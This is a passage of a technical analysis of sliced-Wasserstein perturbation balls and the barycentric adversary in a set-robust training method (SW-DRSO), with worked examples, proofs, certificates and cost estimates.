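apart in $SW$, up to a constant, when the dimension is at least $q$. The corresponding limit for $W$ has an extra factor of $\sqrt d$. With $q=4$, cutting the corrupted share from 10 to 1 per cent lowers the limit only by a factor of about 1.8, so a radius that covers the worst case for sparse outliers has to stay fairly large.

### Deletions and additions

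Deleting an element forces its mass to move to the survivors. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the elements disappears and their mass spreads evenly over the others, the same argument gives

$$SW\le R\sqrt{\varepsilon/d},$$

where $R$ is the root mean square distance between deleted and surviving elements. Adding elements reverses the trip. If $k$ new elements join a set of $n$, they carry a fraction $k/(n+k)$ of the mass, so adding 100 elements to 1,000 corresponds to $\varepsilon\approx0.09$.

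When points are deleted, $SW$ depends more on which points are lost than on how many. Deleting 40 per cent of the 1,024 points of the hollow sphere at random leaves a thinner sample of the same sphere, and $SW$ is about 0.02. Deleting the top 40 per cent as a single cap moves the centre of mass down by 0.4. In each slice, the squared Wasserstein distance is at least the squared shift of the projected mean, so $SW$ is at least $0.4/\sqrt3\approx0.23$, over ten times the value for random deletion. This suits many applications, since an evenly thinned scan is easier to recognize than one with a large hole. But when a scanner loses points, it usually loses them together, where another object blocks the view, and a small ball excludes these deletions.

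In small sets, each element carries a large share of the mass. The social network sets that Chen and colleagues use for ranking average 10 or 11 elements, so their mild condition changes about one element per set.

Duplicating every element of a set leaves its empirical measure unchanged, so the sliced-Wasserstein distance between the original and the enlarged set is zero. Amir and Dym suggest adding the number of elements to the embedding as an extra coordinate. A threat model could similarly place a separate limit on changes in set size.

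### Discounting a small share of the mass

A transport distance doesn't have to charge in full for every outlier. *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation* (2020) calls sensitivity to outliers one of the fundamental shortcomings of optimal transport, and relaxes the rule that all mass must arrive. Under mild assumptions, the resulting cost is at most a constant times the cost without the outliers, wherever they are. Several related distances differ in how they decide what to ignore:

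- Partial transport, as *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) defines it, leaves a prescribed amount of mass where it is.
- Optimal partial transport sets a price $\lambda$ for each unit of mass left unmatched at either end. *Sliced Optimal Partial Transport* (2022) proves that some best plan never matches two points whose transport cost is $2\lambda$ or more.
- *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (2020) edits one of the two distributions before transport and charges for the size of the edit. The edit also identifies the outliers.
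- Unbalanced transport compares distributions whose total masses may differ. Bonet, Nadjahi and colleagues (2023), in *Slicing Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, develop two sliced versions, partly because unbalanced transport is less sensitive to outliers.

Penalizing unmatched mass considerably changes what the earlier budget allows. With $2\lambda=0.04$, no match spans more than 0.2, and an outlier in a cloud of 1,000 points adds at most 0.00004 to the squared transport cost, however far away it is. Under ordinary transport, a single outlier at distance 2 could add 0.004. With the penalty, the same 0.004 is enough for 100 outliers at any distance.

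A distance that ignores some of the mass comes much closer to the usual idea of sparse corruption, but it makes the ball unbounded. The worst-case loss may then be infinite, since an encoder built from sorted projections gives larger and larger outputs as a point moves away. A separate limit on where elements may go, such as the enclosing box, would fix that. The distance can also miss changes to important elements. If it ignores 10 per cent of the mass, it can't detect the loss of one keyword from a set of ten.

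Slicing adds a further choice between selecting the elements to ignore separately in each slice and selecting them once for the whole set. Separate selection may ignore different elements in different directions, and a stray point looks ordinary in any direction at right angles to its displacement. Selecting once avoids this but requires coordination between the slices. Most work on discounted distances compares whole datasets. For example, *Robust Optimal Transport* trains image generators to ignore outliers in their training data. Using these distances to define a perturbation ball for single inputs would be new.

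### Sets that look alike in most slices

A sliced ball of radius $\rho$ can contain much more than the full Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho\sqrt d$ that lies inside it. For example, replacing every point of the hollow sphere with a random point from its cube gives a solid cube. Two random points in that cube are 1.323 apart on average, so the formula for $SW^2$ gives $0.6667-0.6617=0.005$ and $SW\approx0.070$. Shifting the sphere sideways by 0.12 gives the same sliced distance. The full Wasserstein distance between the sphere and the cube is at least 0.28, because most of the cube's points are away from the sphere's surface. A sliced ball of radius 0.071 around the sphere therefore contains the solid cube, but the corresponding full ball of radius $0.071\sqrt3\approx0.12$ does not.

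How large can this gap become? For distributions in a bounded region, Peyré gives a reverse bound for the 1-Wasserstein distance,

$$W_1\le C\,SW_1^{1/d},$$

where $C$ depends on the dimension and the size of the region. An earlier bound by Bonnotte had the weaker exponent $1/(d+1)$. The exponent $1/d$ is the best possible. *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances* (2026) completes the search for the best exponents in this case and connects the problem to discrepancy theory, which studies how evenly a finite set of points can fill a region.

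The connection helps explain the exponent. If $n$ points fill a unit cube in $d$ dimensions evenly, neighbours are about $n^{-1/d}$ apart, which is 0.1 for 1,000 points in three dimensions. When the same points are projected onto a line, the gaps can be close to $1/n$, or 0.001. A slice of a well-chosen set of points therefore looks almost identical to a slice of the solid cube, even though most of the cube is much further than $1/n$ from any of the points.

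For the exponent 2 in the ball of Chen and colleagues, a weaker bound follows directly. In a region of diameter $D$, $W^2\le D\,W_1$, because a squared distance is at most $D$ times the distance itself. Since $SW_1\le SW$, this gives

$$W\le C'\,SW^{1/(2d)}.$$

Halving the limit that this bound places on $W$ requires dividing $\rho$ by $2^{2d}$, which is 64 in three dimensions and $2^{256}$ in the 128 dimensions that Chen and colleagues use. In that case, the bound gives no practical help in choosing $\rho$. *Nearly sharp comparison results* finds that both the average and maximum sliced distances become exponentially coarser than $W$ as the dimension grows, so replacing the average over slices with the maximum doesn't solve the problem.

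$SW$ falls furthest below $W$ when two distributions differ in fine detail. *Geometry and analytic properties of the sliced Wasserstein space* (2023) compares $SW$ with a norm that splits the difference between two distributions into waves and weights each by its frequency. In $d$ dimensions, the weight at frequency $k$ is proportional to $k^{-(d+1)/2}$, compared with $k^{-1}$ for $W$. Doubling the frequency of a ripple in three dimensions therefore halves its contribution to $W$ but cuts its contribution to $SW$ to a quarter. The comparison requires conditions on the densities that finite sets of points do not meet, so it is only a guide for point clouds. It suggests that a sliced ball allows little change in overall position and size but more change in fine texture.

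Sets of at most $N$ elements can't reach the most extreme cases, because for them $W$ is at most an unspecified constant times $SW$. This bound follows from the guarantee that Amir and Dym prove for their Fourier embedding.

In practice, the gap between the sliced distance and $W$ is easier to measure than to bound. *Fast Estimation of Wasserstein Distances via Regression on Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) uses two kinds of sliced distance, one that never exceeds $W$ and one that never falls below it. The upper bound pairs elements by their rank in a single slice and measures the distances between them in the original space. This pairing is a valid coupling, so the result can't be smaller than $W$, which uses the best coupling. Computing it takes little more than a sort, and taking the smallest value over several directions tightens the bound. For any member of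 a sliced ball, $W$ must lie between $\sqrt d\,SW$ and this upper bound.

### Raw elements and learned features

Chen and colleagues define the ball on the elements of a set, but their training method, SW-DRSO, appears to measure distance between learned features. Their settings list an element dimension of 128 for every task, although a point in a scan has only three coordinates. The table shows what each task measures and how far an entire set could shift within the radius in the 128-dimensional space.

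| Task | Original element | Representation before the set encoder | Average set size | $\rho$ | Largest shift of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking similar sets | Item in a social network dataset | Vector for each item | 10–11 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Classifying point clouds | Position in space | Output of an attention network | 1,024 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Expanding a topic | Word | word2vec embedding | About 25 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
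| Classifying aerial images | Image patch | Output of a small neural network | 256 | 0.5 | 5.7 |

Words and network items must first be represented as vectors, because an identification number has no position and "moving it by 0.2" means nothing. Features can also make the ball better reflect changes in content. With raw pixels, brightening a patch of grass may count as a larger change than replacing it with a patch of road, and a good patch encoder could reverse that order.

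When the sliced distance is computed on learned features, the same radius can allow different amounts of change in the input. Suppose all of a network's features are doubled and the next layer's weights are halved. The predictions stay the same, but every sliced distance doubles, so $\rho=0.5$ now allows only half as much change in the original input. Training can alter the feature scale at any step. It can also map very different inputs to nearby features, which enlarges the set of inputs that the ball covers.

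Attention makes the relation between elements and features even harder to predict. If a network processes each point separately and never stretches a distance by more than a factor $L$, then moving a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points by $r$ changes the features by a sliced-Wasserstein distance of at most $Lr\sqrt{\varepsilon/128}$. With an attention network, one stray point can change all 1,024 of the features that SW-DRSO compares. If they all shift by $s$, the sliced-Wasserstein distance is $s/\sqrt{128}$, which is 32 times the distance produced by moving one feature by $s$.

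A feature-space ball also contains sets that no real input produces, such as a set of keyword embeddings that includes a vector halfway between those of two words. Training against these sets may still help, but it requires the model to be robust to changes that can't occur.

### Choosing a radius that preserves the label

Transport distance depends on how much mass moves and how far, but a label can depend on a small part of an object. Suppose the handle of a mug holds 5 per cent of its points, and folding them into the body moves each by 0.3. The sliced distance between the original and the folded mug is at most $0.3\sqrt{0.05/3}\approx0.039$, which is the same as the distance from shifting the whole mug sideways by about 0.07. A ball that allows this harmless shift therefore also contains the mug without its handle, and robust training would teach the classifier to label that shape a mug.

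The radius for keywords raises a similar concern. Chen and colleagues do not give the length of their word vectors. If each vector has length 1 and those of unrelated words are at right angles, and so $\sqrt2$ apart, then replacing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the words with unrelated ones moves the set a sliced distance of at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/128}$. With $\rho=0.1$, the ball would contain every set in which up to 64 per cent of the words are unrelated to the original topic. That includes the severe corruption of 40 per cent, but also many sets that most people would assign to another topic. Longer vectors would make the same radius stricter.

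Two measurements would show whether a radius $\rho$ is reasonable. The first is the sliced distance between clean sets and versions of them with the kind of corruption expected after deployment. To cover 95 per cent of the corrupted versions, $\rho$ has to be at least the 95th percentile of these distances. The second is the smallest sliced distance between two sets with different labels. If $\rho$ is less than half that distance, the triangle inequality ensures that balls around sets with different labels don't overlap, so no set receives contradictory labels. Some labels could still be wrong, because the training data may not include a mug without a handle.

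Sometimes no radius passes both tests. A ball around the hollow sphere needs a radius of about 0.036 to include a copy with 40 per cent of its points replaced. If solid cubes form another class, the radius must stay below half the distance between the two shapes, which is only 0.035. A full Wasserstein ball might not avoid the conflict, because this corruption turns the sphere partly into a solid cube.

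Chen and colleagues report neither measurement. They tune their settings on validation sets with the same kinds of corruption as the test sets. If they chose $\rho$ this way, it reflects the random deletions, additions and replacements they expected, and a different kind of corruption might need a different radius.

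## Finding the worst perturbation inside the ball

Checking whether a given set lies in the sliced ball only requires projecting points onto lines and sorting them. The inner maximization is much harder because it must find the set with the highest loss among the infinitely many in the ball. Projected gradient descent works well for norm balls because they are convex and there is a simple formula for projecting onto them. The sliced ball of Chen and colleagues has these properties only in the space of embeddings, where many vectors don't correspond to any set.

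### Moving masses and moving points

If the positions are fixed and only the masses vary, as with pixel brightness, the sliced ball is convex for the same reason as the full Wasserstein ball. The proof differs only in averaging a separate pair of couplings in each slice.

This doesn't help with any of the four tasks that Chen and colleagues study, because in those tasks each element has mass $1/n$ and the elements themselves change. In each slice, every pairing of the elements gives a convex function of the coordinates. The squared distance is the minimum of these functions, and a minimum of convex functions is usually not convex.

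As with the Chamfer ball, averaging a list with a reordered copy of itself can give a list outside the ball. The lists $(-1,0),(1,0)$ and $(1,0),(-1,0)$ describe the same set, but their average is $(0,0),(0,0)$. In direction $(c,s)$ the original points project to $\pm|c|$ and the averaged points to 0, so the squared distance is $c^2$, which averages $\tfrac12$ over all directions. The sliced distance is therefore about 0.71, and a ball of any smaller radius around the original set contains both lists but not their average. For a larger set, averaging all orderings moves every point to the centre of mass. For the hollow sphere of radius 1, the resulting list is at a sliced distance of $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$, so no ball of smaller radius around the sphere is convex in the coordinates.

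One way around this is to search a convex region inside the sliced ball. If $\delta$ lists the changes in all coordinates of a set of $n$ points, pairing each point with its original gives $SW\le\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt{nd}$. Every perturbation with

$$\|\delta\|_2\le\rho\sqrt{nd}$$

is therefore in the sliced ball, and ordinary projected gradient descent can search this region. For a cloud of 1,024 points in three dimensions and $\rho=0.0365$, the radius of the norm ball is about 2.02.

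Everything this search finds is in the sliced ball, but it misses many of the ball's members. It cannot add or delete points, and it misses sets that are close to the original only because each slice is paired separately. For example, the hollow sphere with 40 per cent of its points scattered at random was at a sliced distance of about 0.036. Under the best single pairing, $\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt{nd}$ is at least 0.10, so the norm ball would need almost three times the radius to include it.

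A wider search could take unconstrained gradient steps and bring the points back whenever they left the ball. No simple formula gives the nearest point set inside the ball, but gradient descent on the sliced distance from the original can move the points back towards it. Thurin, Boyer and Nadjahi (2026), in *Convergence Rates for Distribution Matching with Sliced Optimal Transport*, analyse a scheme of this kind. Each step draws $d$ random, mutually perpendicular directions, matches the points of the two distributions by sorting their projections, and moves each point part of the way towards its match along each direction. They describe the squared sliced distance as smooth but not in general convex along transport paths, and their main convergence rates apply only to Gaussian distributions.

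This descent can stall on finite sets. Suppose the original set is $(0,-1),(0,1)$ and the current one is $(-1,0),(1,0)$. By symmetry, the gradient averaged over all directions has no vertical component, so the points move towards each other along the horizontal axis and stop at $\pm(2/\pi,0)\approx\pm(0.64,0)$. The sliced distance falls only from 0.60 to 0.55, so the points never enter a ball of radius 0.5. A small vertical push would get them moving again, which is one reason to use random directions. Thurin and colleagues note that other researchers have added noise to the descent because of stationary points like this one.

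Stalling is less of a problem for small perturbations. Peyré shows that when the points of a finite set are distinct and move only slightly, $SW^2$ is approximately $W^2/d$, with every point paired with its original. So near the original list, a small enough sliced ball is almost the same as the norm ball above. How small it has to be depends on the gaps between the points, which shrink as a cloud becomes denser.

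### The ball in embedding space

Chen and colleagues' encoder turns the sampled sliced distance into a Euclidean distance between embeddings. If $v_S$ is the embedding of $S$, the ball becomes the set of vectors $v$ with $\|v-v_S\|_2\le\rho$. This set is convex, and projecting onto it shortens $v-v_S$ to length $\rho$ when it is longer than $\rho$. An attack within this ball needs only gradients through the predictor $g$, which turns an embedding into scores.

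The search is difficult because few vectors in this ball are embeddings of sets. Each embedding has $R$ blocks, one for each direction, and each block lists $H$ projections in increasing order. An arbitrary step usually breaks that order. A set of ten elements has only ten distinct projections in each direction, so with $H=128$ each value appears 12 or 13 times in a row, and almost any small change puts some of the equal values out of order.

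The blocks must also be consistent with each other, since they all describe projections of the same elements. In the ranking task, a ten-element set in 128 dimensions has 1,280 adjustable coordinates, while its embedding has $32\cdot128=4{,}096$. The embeddings of ten-element sets therefore span a region of at most 1,280 dimensions, and almost every vector near $v_S$ is not the embedding of any set of that size. An attack could easily find a vector with a very high loss that no corruption of the data could produce.

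### The barycentric adversary

Chen and colleagues search only mixtures of embeddings that come from real training sets. This keeps every block in increasing order, because a weighted average of sorted lists is sorted. They call the method a barycentric adversary, and it replaces the inner maximization as follows:

1. Encode every set in the current minibatch, the small group of training examples that the model processes together.
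2. For each set $S$, take its nearest neighbours in the minibatch by embedding distance, up to $K$ of them and only within distance $\rho$. Call their embeddings $v_1,\dots,v_K$.
3. Give each neighbour a weight $\lambda_k=1/K$.
4. Compute the mixture $\bar v=\sum_k\lambda_k v_k$ and its loss $\ell(g(\bar v),y)$, where $y$ is the label of $S$.
5. Move the weights a step of size $\eta$ along the gradient of the loss, then project them back onto the simplex, the set of nonnegative weights that add up to 1.
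6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for $T$ rounds, and then hold the weights fixed.
7. Update the encoder and the predictor by gradient descent on the clean loss plus $\alpha$ times the loss of the mixture.

The full objective is

$$\min\;\mathbb{E}_{(S,y)}\Big[\ell(g(v_S),y)+\alpha\max_{\lambda}\ell\Big(g\Big(\sum_k\lambda_kv_k\Big),y\Big)\Big],$$

where the outer minimum runs over the parameters of the encoder and the predictor.

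Projecting onto the simplex means subtracting the same number from every weight and setting negative results to 0, with the number chosen so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose four weights start at 0.25 and a gradient step changes them to 0.55, 0.35, 0.25 and −0.15. Subtracting 0.05 and setting the negative result to 0 gives 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, so the adversary has dropped the neighbour that reduced the loss the most.

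With the published settings, the weights may not move far from $1/K$. All the neighbours are within $\rho$ of $S$, so their effects on the loss differ only slightly when $\rho$ is small. If $G$ is the length of the loss gradient in embedding space, one step moves the weight vector by at most $\eta\rho\sqrt K\,G$. Shifting from equal weights to all the weight on one neighbour requires a total movement of $\sqrt{1-1/K}$. The last column of the table gives the average $G$ needed to do this in $T$ steps, with $\eta=0.1$ and a full set of $K$ neighbours.

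| Task | $K$ | $T$ | $\rho$ | $\alpha$ | Gradient length needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking similar sets | 4 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 22 |
| Classifying point clouds | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Expanding a topic | 8 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 17 |
| Classifying aerial images | 16 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

Chen and colleagues do not report gradient lengths. Unless the loss is very steep, the adversary in the ranking and topic tasks trains on something close to a plain average of the neighbours. Going by the indices in the pseudocode, training uses the weights after only $T-1$ updates, so the gradients would have to be even longer to move the weights away from that average.

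Neighbours come from the current minibatch, so the same set has different mixtures each time it appears in training. Each dataset in the ranking task has around a million sets, and a random minibatch may contain few or none within 0.1 of a given set. Chen and colleagues don't report how often a set has any neighbours within the radius, or specify whether a set counts as its own neighbour. If it does and it has no others, the mixture is $v_S$ and the robust term repeats the clean loss.

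### Whether the mixture is a set

Three propositions support the method. Proposition 4.1 states that every mixture is the embedding of a "virtual" set inside the sliced ball. Its proof first shows that the mixture is close enough to $v_S$. Because each $v_k$ is within $\rho$ of $v_S$ and the squared length is a convex function,

$$\Big\|\sum_k\lambda_kv_k-v_S\Big\|_2^2\le\sum_k\lambda_k\|v_k-v_S\|_2^2\le\rho^2.$$

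This part is correct. The proof then replaces the distance between embeddings with the sliced distance between $S$ and the virtual set, which assumes that the virtual set exists. It also treats the distance over $R$ sampled directions as the distance over all directions.

Proposition 4.2 states that the virtual set is a sliced-Wasserstein barycenter of the neighbours, meaning a distribution $\mu$ that minimizes $\sum_k\lambda_kSW(\mu,\mu_{S_k})^2$. The argument holds within each slice. Peyré proves that, on a line, the quantile function of a barycenter is the weighted average of the neighbours' quantile functions, and averaging the embeddings computes this average at the sampled ranks. But the proof then assumes that a single distribution has the averaged quantile function in every direction.

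Two pairs of points in the plane show that it may not exist. Let $A=\{(-1,0),(1,0)\}$ and $B=\{(0,-1),(0,1)\}$, and mix them with equal weights. In direction $(c,s)$, with $c^2+s^2=1$, the projections of $A$ are $\pm|c|$ and those of $B$ are $\pm|s|$. Averaging by rank gives $\pm\tfrac12(|c|+|s|)$, so the mean of the squared projections is

$$\frac{(|c|+|s|)^2}{4}=\frac{1+2|cs|}{4}.$$

For any distribution in the plane, this mean must have the form $ac^2+2bcs+es^2$, where $a$ and $e$ are the mean squares of the two coordinates and $b$ is the mean of their product. The horizontal and vertical directions require $a=e=\tfrac14$. At 45 degrees the averaged slice has a mean square of $\tfrac12$, which requires $b=\tfrac14$. At 135 degrees the mean square is also $\tfrac12$, but $cs$ is negative there, so $b$ would have to be $-\tfrac14$. No distribution satisfies both conditions, so the virtual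 set does not exist. Shrinking $A$ and $B$ by the same factor produces the same contradiction at any radius.

The failure depends on the number of directions. If the encoder used only 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the set $\{(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12),(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)\}$ would match all three averaged slices. But at 135 degrees, both of its points project to 0, while the averaged slice has points at $\pm0.71$.

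In three of the four tasks, Chen and colleagues use 32 directions in a 128-dimensional space, so some set of vectors always matches the mixture. For each rank $h$, we need a vector whose projection onto each direction is the $h$-th number in that direction's block. These conditions are 32 linear equations in 128 unknowns, and they have a solution because random directions are almost certainly independent. Solving them for every rank gives a set of 128 vectors with the required sorted projections.

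But this set has 128 elements even if $S$ has ten, and its elements need not match real words or network items. It can also lie outside the ball when the distance is computed over all directions. For example, with only the two coordinate axes as directions, the same construction turns $\{(0,1),(1,0)\}$ into $\{(0,0),(1,1)\}$. The sampled distance between these two sets is 0, but the sliced distance over all directions is about 0.43. For point clouds, the encoder uses 256 directions in 128 dimensions, so there are more equations than unknowns and the construction generally fails.

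The problem is familiar from earlier work on averaging distributions. Peyré warns that one-dimensional slices built separately need not come from any actual image, and connects this to the difficulty of reconstructing sliced and Radon barycenters, which Bonneel and colleagues studied in 2015. A Radon barycenter averages the slices and then looks for a distribution to fit them, whereas a sliced barycenter minimizes over actual distributions from the start. The mixture in SW-DRSO is the result of the averaging step of a Radon barycenter, and the method never looks for a distribution to fit it.

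A sliced barycenter would give the adversary a real distribution, and it wouldn't be far outside the ball. Let $a$ be the distance from the mixture $\bar v$ to $v_S$, and take the embedding distance to be exact. Then

$$\sum_k\lambda_k\|v_k-\bar v\|_2^2=\sum_k\lambda_k\|v_k-v_S\|_2^2-a^2\le\rho^2-a^2,$$

so at least one neighbour lies within $\sqrt{\rho^2-a^2}$ of the mixture. The sliced barycenter is the distribution closest to the mixture, so it must be at least as close. By the triangle inequality, its distance from $S$ is at most $a+\sqrt{\rho^2-a^2}$, which never exceeds $\sqrt2\,\rho$. Finding it would require another optimization for every change of the weights, and that problem isn't convex when the points can move. For the full Wasserstein distance, Peyré describes a convex version with an entropy term that fixes a grid of possible positions and optimizes only the masses. A grid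 is practical for images, but not for vectors in 128 dimensions.

Some mixtures do correspond to real sets. If one neighbour is a shifted copy of another, their equal mixture is the embedding of the same shape shifted half as far. An equal mixture of a shape and an enlarged copy also corresponds to a real set. The problem arises when the mixed sets have different shapes, which is likely to be common among separate training examples.

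### What the search covers

Proposition 4.3 compares the mixtures with the neighbours themselves. It states that

$$\max_k\,\ell(g(v_k),y)\;\le\;\max_\lambda\,\ell\Big(g\Big(\sum_k\lambda_kv_k\Big),y\Big).$$

The proof is that putting all the weight on one neighbour gives that neighbour's embedding, so the mixtures include every neighbour. Chen and colleagues conclude that their adversary is more conservative than one that only tries the neighbours. But the inequality applies to the exact maximum. A few ascent steps from equal weights may stop at a mixture with a lower loss than the worst neighbour, in which case trying each neighbour would have found a stronger example.

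Whether mixing helps also depends on the predictor $g$. With cross-entropy loss, mixing can increase the maximum loss only if $g$ is nonlinear. If $g$ is linear, the loss is a convex function of the embedding, so its maximum over all mixtures is at one of the neighbours and the two sides of the inequality are equal.

Even then, the possible increase is limited. Chen and colleagues prove that if the loss changes by at most $L_\ell$ per unit of distance in embedding space, the two sides differ by at most $2L_\ell\rho$. The calculation above gives half of that, $L_\ell\rho$, because some neighbour is always within $\rho$ of the mixture.

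Neither bound compares the search with the whole sliced ball. With $K=4$, the weights have three degrees of freedom, while the embeddings have 4,096 dimensions in the ranking task and 32,768 in the point cloud task. The search therefore covers a tiny part of the ball and can miss the errors that motivated the method. In every slice, the highest value in a mixture is a weighted average of the neighbours' highest values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The neighbours are clean training sets. If a corrupted set has a stray element that lies beyond all of them in a sampled direction, no mixture can reproduce that set, even when the ball contains it.

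The loss the adversary finds can therefore be too low, because the search omits most of the ball, or too high, because some mixtures match no set, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true worst case. Training on these mixtures may still make a model more robust, but a low loss on them doesn't prove that it has. Weak approximate attacks on images raised a similar doubt, although their perturbed images were at least meant to be admissible.

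### Neighbours with other labels

The adversary applies the label of $S$ to every mixture, but Chen and colleagues don't state that the neighbours must share that label. Suppose $S$ is a stool and one of its neighbours is a chair. The loss for the label "stool" will probably be highest near the chair, so the adversary moves weight towards it. If all the weight is on the chair, the mixture is the chair's embedding. The clean term then trains the model to label this vector a chair, while the robust term for $S$ trains it to label the same vector a stool.

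The value of $\alpha$ determines how much damage this does. For those two terms alone, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives the chair label a probability of $1/(1+\alpha)$. That is 50 per cent for point clouds, where $\alpha=1$, and about 91 per cent for aerial images, where $\alpha=0.1$. These are also the two tasks in which the weights can most easily reach a single neighbour.

The conflict disappears if sets with different labels are more than $\rho$ apart in embedding space. Training may push them that far apart, since the layers before the encoder can learn features that separate the classes. Chen and colleagues do not report how many neighbours have a different label, so it is unclear how often the conflict occurs.

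Using only neighbours with the same label is an obvious fix, but it could make the search too weak. With a linear predictor, the embeddings assigned to each class form a convex region. If the model classifies all the neighbours correctly, it also classifies every mixture of them correctly, so the adversary can't find new mistakes. Much of the pressure on the boundary between classes may come from neighbours with conflicting labels.

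### Bounding the worst case without a search

Instead of looking for the worst perturbation, one can limit how much any perturbation could change the scores. The $\ell_2$ certificate for images does this, and it carries over to embeddings. Let $F(v)$ be the vector of class scores for an embedding $v$, with Lipschitz constant $L$. If $S'$ is within a sampled sliced distance $\rho$ of $S$, the score vector moves by at most $L\rho$. The most damaging change lowers the top score by some amount $p$ and raises another by $q$, with $p^2+q^2\le L^2\rho^2$. The gap between them then shrinks by $p+q$, which is at most $\sqrt2\,L\rho$. The prediction therefore cannot change if

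$$F_{\text{top}}(v_S)-F_{\text{second}}(v_S)>\sqrt2\,L\rho.$$

With $L=1$, a gap of 0.15 is enough for $\rho=0.1$, and a gap of 0.71 is enough for $\rho=0.5$.

The same argument bounds the loss. Cross-entropy can be written as $\log\sum_j e^{F_j-F_y}$, and since no difference $F_j-F_y$ can rise by more than $\sqrt2\,L\rho$, neither can the loss. The clean loss plus $\sqrt2\,L\rho$ is therefore an upper bound on the inner maximum over the sampled ball. This bound may be far above the maximum, partly because it also covers vectors that match no set. Including those vectors doesn't invalidate the bound, although it could invalidate an adversary's result.

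The guarantee applies to the sampled distance, which can be larger than the sliced distance over all directions. Once the directions are fixed, an attacker can choose changes that show up strongly in them. For a shift of the whole set, the ratio depends on the matrix

$$M=\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^R\omega_r\omega_r^\top.$$

Let $m$ be the largest eigenvalue of the average of $\theta\theta^\top$ over the sampled unit directions $\theta$. For a shift in $d$ dimensions, the sampled distance can be up to $\sqrt{md}$ times $SW$. Random matrix theory gives a ratio of about 3 for 32 directions in 128 dimensions, and about 1.7 for 256 directions. A certificate for all shifts in a sliced ball of radius 0.1 would therefore need a sampled radius of about 0.3 with 32 directions. Perturbations other than shifts could require a larger radius.

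A guarantee in the full Wasserstein distance is easier to obtain. If we use the best coupling for $W$ in every sampled slice, we find that the sampled distance is at most $\sqrt m\,W$, provided $H$ is a multiple of both set sizes. With 32 directions, $\sqrt m$ is about 0.27. If $L=1$ and the gap between the top two scores is 1, the prediction cannot change for any set within a Wasserstein distance of about 2.7. The simpler bound, that the sampled distance never exceeds $W$, would guarantee this only within a distance of 0.71.

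Attacks on real sets can give a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the worst case is at least as bad as any admissible set they find. Candidates could come from the norm-ball search, or from a random search that Chen and colleagues also tested, which samples corrupted sets and trains on those with high loss. One version discards candidates that are too far away in the sliced distance. If the highest loss found this way is close to the Lipschitz bound, both are close to the true worst case. A large gap means that the search is weak or the Lipschitz bound is loose.

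For point clouds, the Lipschitz bound covers changes in the features that the attention network produces but not changes in the scanned coordinates, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

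## What slicing costs and saves

For two large sets, the sliced distance takes far less computation than the full Wasserstein distance. But Chen and colleagues timed their method on sets of about ten elements, where this advantage mostly disappears. Some of the time they save comes from the barycentric adversary, which would also take little computation with other distances.

### Counting operations

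Both exact transport and the Sinkhorn algorithm start by computing the squared distance between every pair of points, which takes about $n^2d$ operations for two sets of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. Exact transport then needs on the order of $n^3\log n$ more, according to Nguyen and colleagues, and Sinkhorn needs about $n^2$ per iteration. A sliced distance with $R$ directions projects and sorts the points in each direction, for a total of

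$$R\,(nd+n\log n).$$

The table applies these formulas with base-2 logarithms and 50 Sinkhorn iterations. The formulas leave out constant factors, so small differences mean little. The last two columns use Chen and colleagues' settings.

| | Raw point cloud | Point cloud features | LiveJournal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, $n$ | 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 |
| Dimensions, $d$ | 3 | 128 | 128 |
| Slices, $R$ | 100 | 256 | 32 |
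| Exact transport | 10.7 billion | 10.9 billion | 16,000 |
| Sinkhorn, 50 iterations | 56 million | 187 million | 18,000 |
| Sliced distance | 1.3 million | 36 million | 42,000 |

For raw point clouds, slicing needs about 8,000 times fewer operations than exact transport and 42 times fewer than Sinkhorn. In 128 dimensions, it needs only five times fewer than Sinkhorn, because projecting the points takes over 90 per cent of the work. For sets of ten elements, slicing needs the most operations of the three.

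Slicing regains its advantage when a program compares many sets, because the program can reuse each set's embedding, while exact transport and Sinkhorn must compute a new coupling for every pair. Comparing all 4,950 pairs among 100 LiveJournal sets takes about 24 million operations with embeddings of 4,096 numbers and 88 million with Sinkhorn.

Memory use differs even more. A coupling between two clouds of 1,024 points has about 1.05 million entries, or 4 megabytes at four bytes each. Holding the couplings for every pair among 100 clouds would take about 21 gigabytes, while the 100 embeddings that Chen and colleagues' encoder produces fit in 13 megabytes. Each slice needs memory proportional to $n$ and doesn't depend on the others, so a program can process slices one at a time when memory is short, or all at once when there is enough. Sinkhorn iterations must run in sequence, although each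 one is easy to parallelize.

### The error from using finitely many slices

The sliced distance is an average over all directions, and a program can only sample some of them. How much this matters is easiest to calculate for a translation. If every point moves by the same vector $t$, the squared cost in direction $\omega$ is $(\omega\cdot t)^2$, which averages $\|t\|^2/d$ over all directions. The average of $(\omega\cdot t)^4$ is $3\|t\|^4/(d(d+2))$, so the variance of the squared cost is

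$$\frac{3\|t\|^4}{d(d+2)}-\frac{\|t\|^4}{d^2}=\frac{\|t\|^4}{d^2}\cdot\frac{2(d-1)}{d+2}.$$

Averaging $R$ independent slices divides the variance by $R$. The standard error of $SW^2$, relative to its true value, is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(d-1)}{(d+2)R}}.$$

With 100 slices, the relative error of $SW^2$ is about 9 per cent in three dimensions and 14 per cent in very high dimensions. Chen and colleagues use 32 slices in 128 dimensions for three of their tasks, which gives an error of 25 per cent, and 256 slices for point clouds, which gives 9 per cent. The relative error of $SW$ is about half as large. For a shift on the boundary of a ball of radius 0.1, an estimate from 32 slices would typically fall between 0.087 and 0.112. Reducing the error of $SW^2$ to 1 per cent would take almost 20,000 slices.

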